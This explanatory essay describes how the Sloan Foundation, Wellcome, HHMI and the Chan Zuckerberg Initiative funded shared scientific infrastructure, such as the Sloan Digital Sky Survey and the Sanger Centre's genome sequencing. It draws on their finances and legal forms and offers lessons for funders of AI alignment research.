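# How Sloan, Wellcome, HHMI and Chan Zuckerberg funded scientific infrastructure, and what funders of AI alignment can learn from it

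## What is scientific infrastructure, and who are the four funders?

Scientific infrastructure is any resource that many researchers use and no single project owns, such as an instrument, a dataset, a software library or a journal. Governments pay for much of it, but private philanthropy has helped pay for some well-known pieces, including a digital survey of the night sky, a genome institute near Cambridge, a database of British volunteers' health, a campus in Virginia where scientists build research tools, and an atlas of human cells. Four funders had a large part in that work: the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation in New York, Wellcome in London, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) in Maryland, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) in California.

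Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Its philanthropic funders look to these cases because they too must decide which shared datasets, software and tests to build, and who will pay for them in ten years.

### Infrastructure and ordinary projects

An ordinary research project has a question, a team and an end date. An astronomer who wants to know how fast one galaxy rotates asks for telescope time, takes the measurement, publishes it and moves on. The builders of scientific infrastructure cannot list in advance the questions other people will use it to answer, and they have to keep working after the first paper comes out.

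The Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS) has both a telescope and a dataset, which we can compare. According to the Sloan Foundation's *2025 Highlights*, the survey's telescope at Apache Point in New Mexico first collected light in 1998, at the end of a long period in which astronomers had competed for observing time and guarded their findings. A telescope can point at only one patch of sky at a time, but a survey team pointed this one on behalf of a much larger group, which allowed the group to share it.

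The dataset is easier to share, because a thousand people can work on the same catalogue at once without getting in each other's way. SDSS reserves new data for its members for a year, then opens all of it to anyone. The Sloan Foundation counts nearly 16,000 peer-reviewed papers based on the data. That figure comes from the survey's own funder, and some researchers would presumably have written other papers with other data, but it is far more than any one team could have produced.

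Software becomes scientific infrastructure once its failure would stop the work of people who had no part in writing it. NumPy, which scientists in many fields use without ever meeting the people who write it, is an example. It is a free software library, a bundle of ready-made code that other programs call on, and it gives the Python programming language fast arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. Most university code is different. Zach Chandler, who directs open scholarship strategy at Stanford, told the Sloan Foundation that the university has around 7,000 sponsored research projects at any given time, all producing code. A script that one doctoral student writes to clean one set of measurements belongs to the project and may be abandoned when the project ends.

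### Why too little of it exists

Economists call a good "public" if one person's use leaves no less for others and the provider cannot easily exclude people who haven't paid. Open datasets and open software come close to meeting both conditions, so their providers cannot easily cover their costs by charging users.

A hypothetical dataset costs $2m a year to maintain and saves each of 1,000 laboratories $10,000 a year. Together the laboratories gain $10m, five times the cost, but none of them would spend $2m to save $10,000. In general, if *n* users each gain *b* from a resource that costs *C*, the resource is worth having whenever *n* × *b* is greater than *C*, but a user acting alone will build it only if *b* is greater than *C*. A fee of $2,000 per laboratory would cover the dataset's cost, but each laboratory does better if the others pay and it does not. Excluding laboratories that refuse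 to pay wastes the benefit they could have had, because serving them would add almost nothing to the cost.

Infrastructure also continues to need upkeep after the praise for building it has ended. The Sloan Foundation observes that universities often fail to give the people who maintain research code the support or recognition they need. A scientist who spends a year on upkeep may therefore have little to show a promotion committee.

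Real resources are only partly public, so the theory predicts too little infrastructure rather than none. Observing time is limited, and so is the staff time for answering users' emails. In 2004 the SDSS team launched CasJobs, a service that lets people run large queries and keep the results in a personal database on the survey's own servers. Users no longer had to download gigabytes of data, but the survey now paid for their storage. Providers can also exclude people. Under a membership model, institutions pay a fee for a share in governance and early use of the results, which outsiders don't get.

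The textbook answer is that the state should pay for scientific infrastructure, and the theory does not single out philanthropists. Stacie Bloom, Sloan's president, makes a narrower case for private money. She writes that the foundation often supported new areas, including digital astronomy, before federal funding was widely available. This is the foundation's own account, but the role it describes is plausible, because a private board can take a risk on an unproven resource before a public agency has a budget line for it.

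### Four costs and a handoff

A funder of infrastructure faces four costs. The first is design, which means deciding what to build, for whom and on what terms. The SDSS astronomers decided to make their data open in the 1990s, while they were still planning the survey. The second is construction. SDSS had to build a telescope, a camera and a spectrograph (an instrument that splits light into its colours), but the team soon found that this hardware was "only half the challenge", because the telescope was producing hundreds of gigabytes a night that nobody could use without an archive.

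Operation is the cost of running the resource as its designers intended, which for a survey includes observers, electricity and computing. Maintenance is the recurring work that keeps a finished resource usable: repairs, updates, curation, security and user support. The people who look after the SDSS catalogue have posed for a photograph beside a heap of nearly 2,000 failed hard drives. Anne-Marie Weijmans, who manages the survey's data releases, spends much of her time making sure that newcomers have documentation they can follow. Operation and maintenance overlap, but maintenance can continue after operation ends, because a closed telescope's archive still needs care for as long as anyone uses it.

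A resource that lasts *T* years costs *D* + *C* + *T*(*O* + *M*), where *D* is the cost of design, *C* is the cost of construction, and *O* and *M* are the yearly costs of operation and maintenance. Only the last term grows with the life of the resource. If *O* + *M* is a tenth of *C*, running the resource for ten years costs as much as building it.

Accounting practice makes maintenance easy to overlook. HHMI's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) treat new buildings and equipment as assets that lose their value over 35 years and five years respectively, but count repairs and maintenance as an immediate expense. In the year to August 2025, HHMI recorded $142m of depreciation and amortisation, about 14% of its total expenses, and bought $93m of buildings and equipment. Depreciation is an estimate of wear, not a measure of repair spending, but it gives some idea of how quickly a large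 stock of laboratories and instruments ages.

Grants rarely last as long as the resources they pay for. HHMI's grants, for example, generally run for one to five years. Someone has to pay for the resource after that, and the usual hope is a handoff, the transfer of its costs or control from its first funder to someone else. A handoff can transfer costs without control, as when a government agency takes over the bill while the founding team keeps making the decisions.

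The Care Board is a website that the economist Misty Heggeness and her team launched in April 2025. It uses public statistics to measure the care that Americans give each other, paid and unpaid, and the Sloan Foundation presents it as part of its economics programme. Heggeness says she would love the federal government to adopt the dashboard as its own, which is reasonable because the government already collects the underlying data. The handoff is still a hope, and will remain one until an agency includes the work in its budget.

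### The four funders

The funders differ greatly in size. HHMI and Sloan both have audited accounts. Sloan's latest are its *Financial Statements and Supplementary Information* for 2025. Wellcome publishes its charitable spending each year, and Civil Society's *Wellcome’s investments near £40bn as charitable spending rises* (2026) gives the size of its portfolio.

CZI is harder to measure because it consists of several legal entities with a private company at the centre. *The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative cut 70 jobs* (Lake, 2026) reports an operating budget of about $1bn a year. Only partial figures are available for assets. ProPublica lists $5.4bn for the CZI foundation, apparently at the end of 2022, and *Chan Zuckerberg Biohub Inc*, Grantable's summary of tax filings, gives $1.5bn for the research organisation Biohub in 2024. Neither figure includes the company's own assets.

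| Funder | Origin | Assets | Yearly spending | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloan Foundation | 1934, Alfred P. Sloan Jr. of General Motors | $2.34bn (December 2025) | $107m, of which $91m in grants | US private foundation |
| Wellcome | 1936, will of the drug maker Henry Wellcome | £39.9bn portfolio; £35.7bn after liabilities (September 2025) | £1.92bn | UK charitable trust |
| HHMI | 1953, the industrialist Howard Hughes | $29.5bn (August 2025) | $1.05bn, of which $847m on medical research | US public charity; medical research organisation |
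| CZI | 2015, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan | No combined figure | About $1bn | Private company beside several nonprofits |

Sloan spent the equivalent of 4.7% of its year-end investments, Wellcome 4.8% and HHMI 3.8%, a gap due partly to the law.

### How legal form shapes what they fund

Sloan gives money to other people and runs very little itself. Grants made up 85% of its expenses in 2025, and its whole payroll, benefits included, cost less than $10m. As a private foundation it must also meet a minimum payout. US tax law requires a grant-making foundation to distribute about 5% of the value of its investment assets each year, with a further year to make up any shortfall, and reasonable costs of making the grants count towards the total. Sloan's 4.7% is near that floor, since the law looks at average assets over the year and Sloan's were lower at the start. (The accounts also record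 grants when Sloan approves them, while the legal test counts money paid out, so the comparison is rough.)

The payout rule sets how much Sloan must spend but not what it funds, so a grant to repair an old database counts as much as a grant to start a new one. Sloan is limited more by its size and by how far ahead it commits money. With about $91m a year for everything from economics to theatre, it could hardly fund a large observatory alone, and it has provided roughly a quarter of the money for SDSS over more than 25 years. At the end of 2025 the foundation owed its grantees $78.5m, less than one year's grants, and it had no conditional grants outstanding. Its accounts therefore show no commitment to keep anything running for decades, and a funder like this has to provide long-term support by renewing grants.

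HHMI works under a different rule because it is a medical research organisation. The Internal Revenue Service's *§ 1.170A–9* (2014) requires such an organisation to engage directly and continuously in medical research, in conjunction with a hospital. An organisation passes if it devotes more than half its assets to that research *or* spends 3.5% of the market value of its endowment on it, measured over the previous year or the previous four years together. If it fails both tests, it may still qualify after the tax authority weighs the circumstances, above all how far it fell short. People often simplify this rule, and HHMI's *2011 Annual Report* states it more strictly than the regulation does. According to the report, HHMI must spend at least 3.5% of its endowment each year on direct medical research and related overhead, and grants do not count.

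HHMI has to rely on the 3.5% test because its land, buildings and equipment are worth only $760m of its $29.5bn in assets, far too little for the half-of-assets test. Its medical research spending in the latest accounts equals 3.1% of year-end investments, or 3.6% with general and administrative costs included. The tax calculation uses its own definitions and periods, so these percentages cannot show whether HHMI passes, but they suggest that it has little room to shift money from its own laboratories to outside grants.

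A microscope that HHMI's employees build at Janelia, its Virginia campus, helps the institute meet the test, but a grant to an outside group that maintains the microscope's software does not. HHMI also employs scientists inside universities, on renewable terms (currently seven years for its Investigators), and pays the universities for their laboratory space. It now has more than 300 scientists at Janelia and at more than 60 host institutions. Because HHMI generally accepts no donations, it pays almost the entire cost of whatever it builds.

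HHMI's legal class also has a financial advantage. As a public charity, HHMI is exempt from the 5% floor for private foundations, and on investments of $27.3bn the difference between 3.5% and 5% is about $410m a year. The terms were less certain in the past. The Scientist's *HHMI to Boost, Broaden Spending on Research* describes a 1980s settlement that obliged the institute to add $50m a year to the $200m it was then spending on medical research, and allowed it for the first time to finance education grants and fellowships for independent researchers.

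Wellcome makes grants to outsiders and also owns a large research institute, the Wellcome Sanger Institute, which is operated by Genome Research Limited, a charity that Wellcome lists as a subsidiary. Wellcome itself is a charitable trust whose only trustee is a company, The Wellcome Trust Limited. English charity law sets no fixed yearly spending percentage like the American 5%, but Wellcome has set itself a target of spending £16bn over ten years, of which 2024/25 was the third.

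Wellcome's *Annual Financial Report* (2026) describes the investment portfolio as Wellcome's only source of funds and reports a return of 10.2% in the year to September 2025. Wellcome therefore does not need to please donors or wait for a government budget, though it is exposed to the markets. It can also support a subject for a very long time, as it has with mitochondrial research in Newcastle for more than 30 years. The original fortune came from Henry Wellcome's drug company, whose dividends supported the trust until the company was sold, according to DevelopmentAid's *Top grantees and funding priorities of the Wellcome Trust*.

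CZI's founders chose a company form, which leaves them the most discretion. A limited liability company (LLC) can make grants, buy shares in businesses and pay for political advocacy. Unlike a foundation, it has no minimum payout and files no public return. The nonprofits that work alongside it do have such duties. Biohub says it works through Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, Inc., which it describes as a medical research organisation; the LLC, which supplies strategy, funding and operational support; a private foundation; and a donor-advised fund, an account from which donors recommend grants. A separate nonprofit handles advocacy and had expenses of $32m in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Advocacy*.

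Money that has entered one of the charities must stay in charitable use, but the owners can direct money still in the company wherever they choose. Their public pledge to give away 99% of their wealth is a moral commitment, not a legal one. Zuckerberg and Chan used that freedom in November 2025, when they announced in *An update from our founders* that they were making Biohub their primary philanthropic effort.

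Biohub may not work under the same rule as HHMI, although its self-description implies that it does. The aggregator Grantable takes Biohub's 2024 figures from Form 990-PF, which private foundations file. A medical research organisation with public-charity status would normally file a different form. Grantable may have mislabelled the form, or Biohub's status may have changed since then. If Biohub now relies on the 3.5% test, it has the same legal reason as HHMI to build tools in its own laboratories instead of paying others to build them.

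## How did the Sloan Foundation choose and sustain a survey of the sky?

In the 1980s astronomers still recorded large surveys on photographic plates, which took a long time to expose and develop and usually stayed with whoever had taken them. The astrophysicist Jim Gunn had pioneered the use of charge-coupled devices (CCDs) in astronomy. These chips turn light into digital information, and with enough of them on one telescope, astronomers could make a map of the sky that a computer could search.

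A team of astrophysicists met in 1988 to design a survey of the sky. According to the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS), they aimed to measure a million galaxy redshifts, about a hundred times the number of targets then available. A redshift is the stretching of a galaxy's light, which shows roughly how far away the galaxy is. One telescope would photograph the sky to find galaxies, then switch to a spectrograph to measure them.

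### Why Sloan agreed

The Sloan Foundation began supporting the survey in 1992, although it had no wider astronomy programme. The fullest account of its reasons is *Taking to the Stars*, a case study the Science Philanthropy Alliance published in December 2017. It draws heavily on Evan Michelson, who was then running the foundation's SDSS grants. Michelson says the survey appealed to Sloan as discovery science, research into basic questions with no product in view. Gunn also proposed to make the data public after a year, and the foundation wanted astronomers to get used to sharing.

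The cost was low enough for Sloan's money to matter. Michelson says that if the project had cost ten times as much, the foundation might not have been able to take part. Sloan had reasoned this way before. According to FirstPrinciples, Sloan dropped biomedical research in the early 1960s, after the US National Institutes of Health's budget had almost quintupled in five years and made the foundation's contribution look minor. Michelson was explaining a successful decision 25 years after it was made, so he may make it sound tidier than it was, but his reasons fit the foundation's earlier behaviour.

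Gunn's team needed $25m for the first phase. After outside experts reviewed the plan, Sloan's board approved $8m over three to four years, which left the team to find the other $17m. The foundation set its contribution by asking what the researchers needed, what it could afford and what they could raise elsewhere. Sloan acted as an anchor funder, one whose early or largest commitment persuades others to contribute.

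### Delays, overruns and the decision to continue

The project soon ran late. The camera sometimes failed, the telescope needed technology that did not yet exist, and costs rose. If Sloan paid its $8m on schedule, that money had run out by 1996, about two years before the telescope made its first observations.

The survey's telescope first recorded starlight, a milestone called first light, on the night of 9–10 May 1998, according to Knapp's *First Light on the Sloan Digital Sky Survey*. Gunn (2006), in *The 2.5 m Telescope of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey*, also gives May 1998. The Alliance mistakenly dates first light to 1997. The Moon was full that night in May and the baffles that keep out stray light were missing, so the observers could not see faint objects. Two weeks later, with the baffles on and a dark sky, the images were close to the quality the survey needed.

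Just after a successful observing run in October 1999, the team found that the secondary mirror was broken, and lost about three months to repairs (Gunn, 2000, *Status of the SDSS Project at APO as of April 2000*). Regular operations began in 2000, eight years after Sloan first supported the project.

Michelson says that the question in such cases is always "how long do we stay with this?" The foundation took first light as a sign of progress and continued to pay. That was a sensible test because first light showed that the camera, telescope and software worked together. This was new evidence about what further money would buy, which the amount already spent could not provide. But Michelson does not say what result would have made Sloan stop. The Alliance also published the case as a success story, and such stories are unlikely to include foundations that were just as patient with telescopes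 that never worked.

The overruns help explain why Sloan's first grant, $8m, was 32% of the $25m originally requested, while the Alliance puts the foundation's share at 20 to 25% of the cost of every phase. Physics World's *Sloan Survey sees first light* (1998) gave the cost as $77m, about three times the request, and $8m is only 10% of that. To reach 20 to 25%, Sloan would have had to contribute $15m to $19m, or roughly $7m to $11m more than its first grant. This is plausible, since by 2017 the foundation had made 16 grants to the survey, worth about $60m in 2016 dollars. But the $77m is a press figure from before regular observing began, and it may leave out some of the running costs. If it does, Sloan would have had to give even more to reach that share.

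### What members buy

Universities pay most of the rest. Jerry Ostriker, one of the survey's early leaders, proposed that they join as subscribers. The Alliance had more than 54 university partners in 2017.

A university joins by signing a memorandum of understanding with the Astrophysical Research Consortium (ARC), which controls the survey's budget. The memorandum sets out what the university will contribute and when. Full membership typically cost about $1m over five years when the Alliance was writing, and the full fee for the current fifth phase is $1.15m (SDSS, 2026). Members can also contribute work, if it replaces something the survey would otherwise have to buy.

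In return, the university gets a say in running the survey. SDSS's *After Sloan-V (AS5) Joining Document* (2026), the proposed rules for the next survey, gives each full member one vote on the Advisory Council, which represents the partner institutions, and a seat on a second body for the scientific collaboration. A member's researchers can help plan the observations and use new data during the one-year embargo before public release.

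The survey's team estimated the fee at about $10,000 per participant per year. At that rate, a fee of $1m over five years, or $200,000 a year, covers 20 people, which is a realistic number for one university's astronomers, postdoctoral researchers and students. The US government's National Science Foundation (NSF) lists 51 institutions and more than 900 scientists in its award record for phase three, or about 18 scientists per institution.

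Full members can add people at no extra charge, which gives a department a reason to involve its whole staff. Smaller departments can buy slots instead. Under the proposed rules, a slot costs a fifth of the full fee and normally covers one senior scientist, one postdoctoral researcher and the students they supervise. An institution with three slots, which cost $750,000, has the same voting power as a full member that has paid $1.25m. Small departments at different universities can pool their slots to reach the three needed for a vote.

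Universities pay for data they could have for free a year later because astronomers get credit for publishing first, and because a department that waits has no influence over where the telescope points. The embargo lets the survey sell early access while still releasing the data to everyone eventually, which eases the free-rider problem that open datasets usually face. A university that stops paying will normally lose early access to data taken after the missed payment.

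The membership model favours universities that can raise a million dollars, though the survey has made some allowance for others. SDSS's *External Collaborator Policy* lets outsiders work with members on unreleased data under set procedures, and Sloan has financed a mentoring programme that helps students and faculty from under-represented minorities at non-member institutions become full members. Michael Blanton, who directed phase four, credits the foundation with turning open data and diversity from "nice-to-haves" into "got-to-haves". Fee-paying members benefit from a longer embargo, so it probably helped that Sloan, a large contributor, wanted the data made public.

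Universities also subsidise the survey by waiving their overhead, the surcharge they add to grants for buildings and administration. ARC requires this waiver whenever it pays a member university to build hardware or write software, except for the operation of Apache Point. SDSS calls the waiver critical to its success in winning support from agencies, foundations and institutions, and a foundation would naturally prefer its money to go on instruments and staff.

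Sloan's money reduced the number of memberships that phase five had to sell. Inside Philanthropy's *In a New Golden Age of Astronomy, Millions to Map the Universe* (2017) put the estimated budget at $60m, of which Sloan promised $16m, or 27%. The remaining $44m equals about 38 full memberships at $1.15m each. Without Sloan, the survey would have needed the equivalent of 52. Other funders also contributed, so the actual number needed was lower, but recruiting 14 more universities before there was any hardware to show them would have been hard.

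### Renewal one phase at a time

Sloan decides on each phase separately. The survey has had five, and its scientific aims have changed each time.

| Phase | Observing | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2000–2005 | Mapping 10,000 square degrees of sky |
| Two | 2005–2008 | Completing the map; the Milky Way's halo; supernovae |
| Three | 2008–2014 | Dark energy, planets, infrared study of the Milky Way |
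| Four | 2014–2020 | Quasars, 10,000 nearby galaxies, a second telescope in Chile |
| Five | From 2020, ending about 2027 | Both hemispheres: the Milky Way, black holes, gas in and between galaxies |

The survey's second phase was partly meant to finish the work of the first. Fermilab, a US government physics laboratory, explained in its *Proposal letter regarding the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* that by June 2005 the survey would have covered two large regions of sky with a gap between them, mainly because bad weather had slowed the observers. Another three years would fill the gap and allow for two new projects, with no major new hardware. SDSS's *A new survey* (2005) records that the foundation, NSF, the Department of Energy and the members completed the funding package in late June, just as the original five years ran out.

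The switch from imaging to spectroscopy was a larger change. An image shows where an object is and how bright it looks, while a spectrum shows how it is moving and what it is made of. Other facilities were about to surpass the imaging technology SDSS had used in its first two phases, so the team dropped imaging and concentrated on spectra across wide areas of sky. A project with guaranteed money might have kept its famous camera for longer. The Alliance credits both the periodic reviews and the members, whose subscriptions kept the survey in touch with what astronomers wanted. Both explanations are reasonable, but we can't tell from one survey how much each factor contributed.

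Successive phases share equipment, which makes renewal cheaper than starting again. At the end of phase two, the staff updated the telescope's operating manuals, made an inventory of the property and left the observing systems in place for phase three. They scrapped and sold about 2,000 used plates that had been drilled for particular patches of sky. SDSS's *2008 Third Quarter Report* forecast that observatory support would cost $290,000 less than planned that year, because the start of phase three left less to close down.

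Sloan's reviews became elaborate. The foundation granted $10m for phase four in 2012, two years before observing began. For phase five, the astronomers spent nearly a year planning before the foundation invited a formal proposal. Preparing and reviewing the proposal took another six months. It ran to nearly 200 pages, 12 outside reviewers returned more than 50 pages of comments, and the team replied with more than 25 pages of its own. Michelson then presented the file to his colleagues a second time before it went to the board, which approved the $16m in October 2017.

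Between renewals Sloan mostly leaves the scientists alone and does not direct their research. It checks progress once a year against management, budget and hardware targets, and against scientific targets such as the number of stars or galaxies observed. It also wants to know that the survey has capable leaders and a sound management plan.

Even so, phase five overran. The Astrophysical Research Consortium (2017) had planned to observe from July 2020 to June 2025. In 2022 the Sloan Foundation granted another $6m so that the team could finish a robotic observing system and a new instrument, and extend observations to 2026–2027. This brought the foundation's contribution to $22m, more than a third above its original promise. Six months of preparation and review had produced a good scientific plan but not an accurate budget or timetable, and the foundation again chose to pay for the work to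 be finished.

### The archive and its outside users

The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, gave $4m between 2001 and 2006 towards phase one's observers' salaries, maintenance, data distribution and help for people using the database. In 2008 the managers budgeted $411,000 for data distribution, only 12% of planned cash spending before reserves.

The archive still aged, and in 2017 the Sloan Foundation granted $731,000 to upgrade its two main systems, both dating from a design of the early 2000s. A server at the University of Utah holds the images and spectra, mostly for professional astronomers. Another at Johns Hopkins University holds the catalogue, which links SDSS to other astronomical datasets. The grant was less than 5% of the $16m that Sloan approved for new observations in the same year.

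Most people who benefit from the archive have never paid a membership fee. In the third quarter of 2008, members published 14 papers using data that was not yet public, while outsiders published 111 using public data. The comparison leaves out members' papers on public data, so it exaggerates the gap. In 2017, the Alliance reported more than 7,800 papers since the survey began, 80% of them by scientists with no formal connection to SDSS. An undated Sloan Foundation page puts the total at nearly 10,000 papers, with over 500,000 citations, while the foundation's *2025 Highlights* puts it at nearly 16,000 papers. If outsiders' share has held steady, they would have written almost 8,000 papers even on the lower total.

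These totals depend on the counting method. In 2008 the team searched for refereed papers with "SDSS" or "Sloan Survey" in the title or abstract. That search would include some papers that only mention the survey and miss others that use its data without naming it there. The outsiders' majority is too large for such errors to explain.

### The trouble with the name

The consortium's leaders named the survey and its telescope after the foundation early on, in thanks for its support. Michelson says the name later made it harder to raise money from other philanthropists. He does not explain why, but other foundations probably did not want to pay for something that carried a rival's name, and they may have assumed that Sloan would cover any shortfall.

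Sloan's name on the survey has not deterred every other funder. The Sloan Foundation lists the Simons Foundation and the Heising-Simons Foundation among the supporters of phase five. Nobody can say how much more the survey would have raised without Sloan's name. Michelson advises foundations to put their names on a project only if they are ready to support it for the long term, or to accept a new name when they leave.

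### After Sloan-V

The proposed next survey is called After Sloan-V, or AS5. The name follows a custom for phases still being planned, so it does not imply a break with the foundation. SDSS (2007) called phase three "After SDSS-2", and SDSS (2012) called phase four "After SDSS-3".

AS5 would observe from 2027 to the end of 2032, using the two existing telescopes and perhaps up to three more. SDSS's *The After Sloan-V (AS5) Survey* says that most of the hardware is already in place. The planners still need money before observing starts, and in 2026 they began asking universities for it.

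Full membership costs $1.25m, with a discount for paying early. Each dollar received before 15 August 2026 earned 60 cents of extra credit, so a university could cover the whole fee with $781,250. The bonus is 30 cents until 15 February 2027, which brings the price to $961,538. Institutions new to the survey can instead join phase five and AS5 together for $1.7m, saving $700,000, but they cannot also use the early-payment discount.

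The discount compensates contributors for risk. If ARC cancels AS5 before operations start, they get back only a proportional share of whatever cash remains after the final bills. Keith Hawkins, the AS5 director, tells prospective members in an SDSS letter that their early support will help in "early discussions with funding agencies and foundations". The universities' seed money is therefore meant to help attract other funders, as an anchor funder's grant would.

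Hawkins does not name any foundation that has promised money, and the other AS5 fundraising documents mention no commitment from Sloan. Sloan's accounts showed no conditional grants outstanding at the end of 2025, though it could have approved one since. Sloan committed to phases four and five at least two years before observing was due to begin, whereas AS5 is due to begin within months. Phase two is the more encouraging precedent, because its backers completed its funding in the final days of phase one.

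## Why did Wellcome build a genome sequencing institute and then expand it?

Sloan helped pay for a survey that other people owned. Wellcome took a larger role in sequencing the human genome by setting up a company, buying a site and becoming the owner of a research institute. A genome is an organism's complete DNA, and sequencing it means working out the order of its chemical letters, or bases. Human DNA has about three billion bases. The institute, the Sanger Centre at Hinxton near Cambridge, sequenced about a third of the first human genome, more than any other centre.

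### From a worm to an institute

John Sulston joined the Medical Research Council's (MRC) laboratory in Cambridge in 1969 to study the nematode worm *C. elegans*. He traced how its cells divide, and in 1983 he began a physical map of its genome, an ordered set of overlapping pieces of DNA that other biologists could use to find genes. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) quotes him calling himself "not a proper scientist", because he made maps instead of pursuing particular problems. Sulston worked with Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis, and they shared their data with other worm laboratories long before publishing it.

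James Watson, who ran the genome programme at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), saw the nearly finished map of the worm's genome taped to a wall at a conference in 1989. He decided that the human project should copy the worm researchers' methods. The MRC and NIH paid to start sequencing the worm. Sulston also asked Wellcome for funding, but it refused because the worm had no obvious medical use.

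Wellcome reconsidered after an American entrepreneur, Frederick Bourke, tried to recruit Sulston and Waterston to sequence the human genome privately. Watson warned the MRC that it might lose Sulston. According to yourgenome's *Giants in genomics*, Sulston applied to Wellcome and the MRC for funding for a new institute. In 1992 the two funders agreed to support it together. The MRC would pay to sequence the worm, and Wellcome would pay to sequence human and yeast DNA.

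Public agencies took the early risk, and Wellcome joined once the worm genome project had shown that the team and its methods worked. Sloan's president says that private money often comes first, but here it came after public money.

Wellcome had never run a research station before. In *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* (2011), Michael Morgan, who later became chief executive of the Hinxton campus, calls the decision a "pragmatic response" to needing a large facility quickly. He and Sulston considered several universities, but none could provide the space in time. They also visited a poultry research centre, where Sulston thought the chicken sheds would do. Wellcome bought a former engineering research station at Hinxton in autumn 1992 and refitted its metallurgy laboratories within months. The first staff arrived in March 1993, and Fred Sanger, who had invented the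 sequencing method they used, opened the centre that October.

Wellcome also had money to spend. Maxson Jones and colleagues quote a 2011 interview in which Sulston and Waterston recalled that the trust had "reorganized their stocks in the late '80s" and "needed some decent flagship projects". The two scientists were describing the trust's finances as outsiders, and they gave no sum. Still, new wealth would help explain why Wellcome founded its first institute so soon after refusing to fund work on the worm genome.

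### Sequencing as a production line

The centre mapped DNA before sequencing it. Its scientists cut the genome into long pieces and inserted each one into a bacterium or yeast cell, which copied the piece as it multiplied. They compared these copies, called clones, to find which pieces overlapped and put them in order.

Technicians then broke each clone into small fragments because a machine in 1997 could read only a few hundred letters at a time, according to an account that Wellcome published by Tim Hubbard, who joined the centre that year. One computer program joined the readings by matching their overlaps, and another estimated how likely each letter was to be wrong. The main bottleneck was the last stage, finishing, in which people closed the gaps and corrected the errors.

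Covering the genome's three billion bases once takes six million readings of 500 bases each, and assembly needs several times as many because the readings must overlap. In 1997 the public project set its standard for finished sequence at 99.99% accuracy, which would still allow 300,000 errors in a whole genome.

A university laboratory could carry out any of these steps, but keeping them all at the same pace for years was much harder. If the mappers fell behind, the machines had nothing to sequence, and if the finishers did, rough sequence piled up. A department that trains doctoral students to answer their own questions is poorly suited to this kind of work. By the mid-1990s the centre had 17 sequencing groups, ten of them working on human DNA.

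In 1996 the centre planned to increase its output within three years from 20 million bases a year to 100 million a year. At the higher rate, sequencing a sixth of the human genome would take five years and a third would take ten, so any larger share would need more machines and people.

### The Bermuda principles

In February 1996, Wellcome sponsored a meeting of about 50 scientists and officials in Bermuda. Sulston and Waterston argued there that sequencing centres should release their data without an embargo like the Sloan survey's. At the time, American funders let their teams keep data for six months before releasing it.

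Sulston wrote the proposal on a whiteboard. Large centres would automatically release any assembled stretch longer than 1,000 bases, preferably every day, and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. All of it would be free for anyone to use in research and development.

Fast release let each centre see what the others had done, which reduced duplication and exposed mistakes. It also stopped the largest centres from exploiting the data before anyone else could. Another concern was that companies were applying for patents on fragments of genes whose function nobody understood. A patent has to cover something new, so publishing a sequence made such claims harder to win. In the United States, inventors could still patent a gene once they had found a use for it.

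Maynard Olson, a leading yeast geneticist, favoured open data but boycotted the meeting. He argued that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was working and its technician competent. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, of a private non-profit institute, objected to imposing one rule on every laboratory. Some of these doubts proved justified. A month before the meeting, the Sanger Centre was releasing data weekly, and in 1997 some centres released it only every three months. Daily release was partly an aspiration, but even weekly release was far faster than the old rule required.

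The principles had force because Wellcome and NIH together paid for 90% of the human sequencing. Wellcome made the principles a condition of its grants. NIH also required rapid release, but American law did not let it forbid patents outright. Germany's research ministry had promised a group of drug companies three months of privileged access to data. In March 1997, American officials warned the ministry that keeping this policy would exclude Germany from the project, and by the next year's meeting the ministry had exempted its sequencing teams from the policy.

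SDSS could not easily have adopted the same rule of immediate release, because its universities pay partly for early access. A funder can insist on immediate release if it covers nearly all the costs, but one that pays a quarter has to offer the other contributors something for their money. The genome project could also release its data more easily than UK Biobank, the database of British volunteers' health, because a reference sequence has no medical records attached.

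### The 1998 expansion

In May 1998 Venter announced a company, later named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome within three years. BioWorld reported that Perkin-Elmer, an instrument maker, would invest $200m, and that the venture would sell the data and patent some genes. Celera planned to skip the mapping stage, break up the whole genome at once and use computers to reassemble it. Venter promised to release data every three months, but nothing bound the company to do so.

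Wellcome responded the day after the company was formed, according to BioWorld. The Sanger Centre's *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Increase in Human Genome Sequencing* (13 May 1998) reports that Wellcome increased the share of the genome the centre would sequence from one sixth to one third. Wellcome added £110m over seven years to the £95m it had already committed, for a total of £205m. It also said it was ready to challenge patents based on DNA sequence alone, and offered to discuss sequencing up to half of the genome in Britain.

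The centre had probably asked for an expansion before Celera arrived, since a funder is unlikely to plan seven years of spending at short notice. If so, Celera's arrival, to which BioWorld called the expansion a "direct challenge", influenced when Wellcome announced the money and how it explained the decision.

Wellcome soon also sped up its payments. In spring 1999 the public project moved its target for a working draft from 2001 to 2000. The Sanger Centre's *UK & America accelerate Human Genome Project for year 2000* (1999) says that Wellcome would release £48m over the next 12 months, partly so that the centre could hire more staff. That is nearly a quarter of the £205m.

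### Did the money keep the genome public?

Wellcome Genome Campus' *The Wellcome connection* credits Wellcome's backing with keeping the results public. Wellcome owns the campus, so this is the funder's own view, but events in 1998 partly support it. After Celera's announcement, some Americans called for an end to federal funding, and in June a committee of the House of Representatives asked whether the public project had become redundant. Officials at the US Department of Energy considered working with Celera, but the plan collapsed after Wellcome's leaders found out. By the time the committee met, Wellcome had promised to pay for a third of the genome and offered to discuss paying for more, so American politicians could not have ended the public effort alone.

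Wellcome paid for only a third of the genome, however. American agencies paid for most of the rest, and the public sequence needed their money as much as Wellcome's. Francis Collins, who led the NIH programme, told the committee that only the public project was committed to closing every gap, and that a company's promises of access could change with its shareholders. Celera stopped sequencing in 2001 with an incomplete draft. If the public project had ended in 1998, biologists would have depended on a draft that Celera controlled and had no duty to finish.

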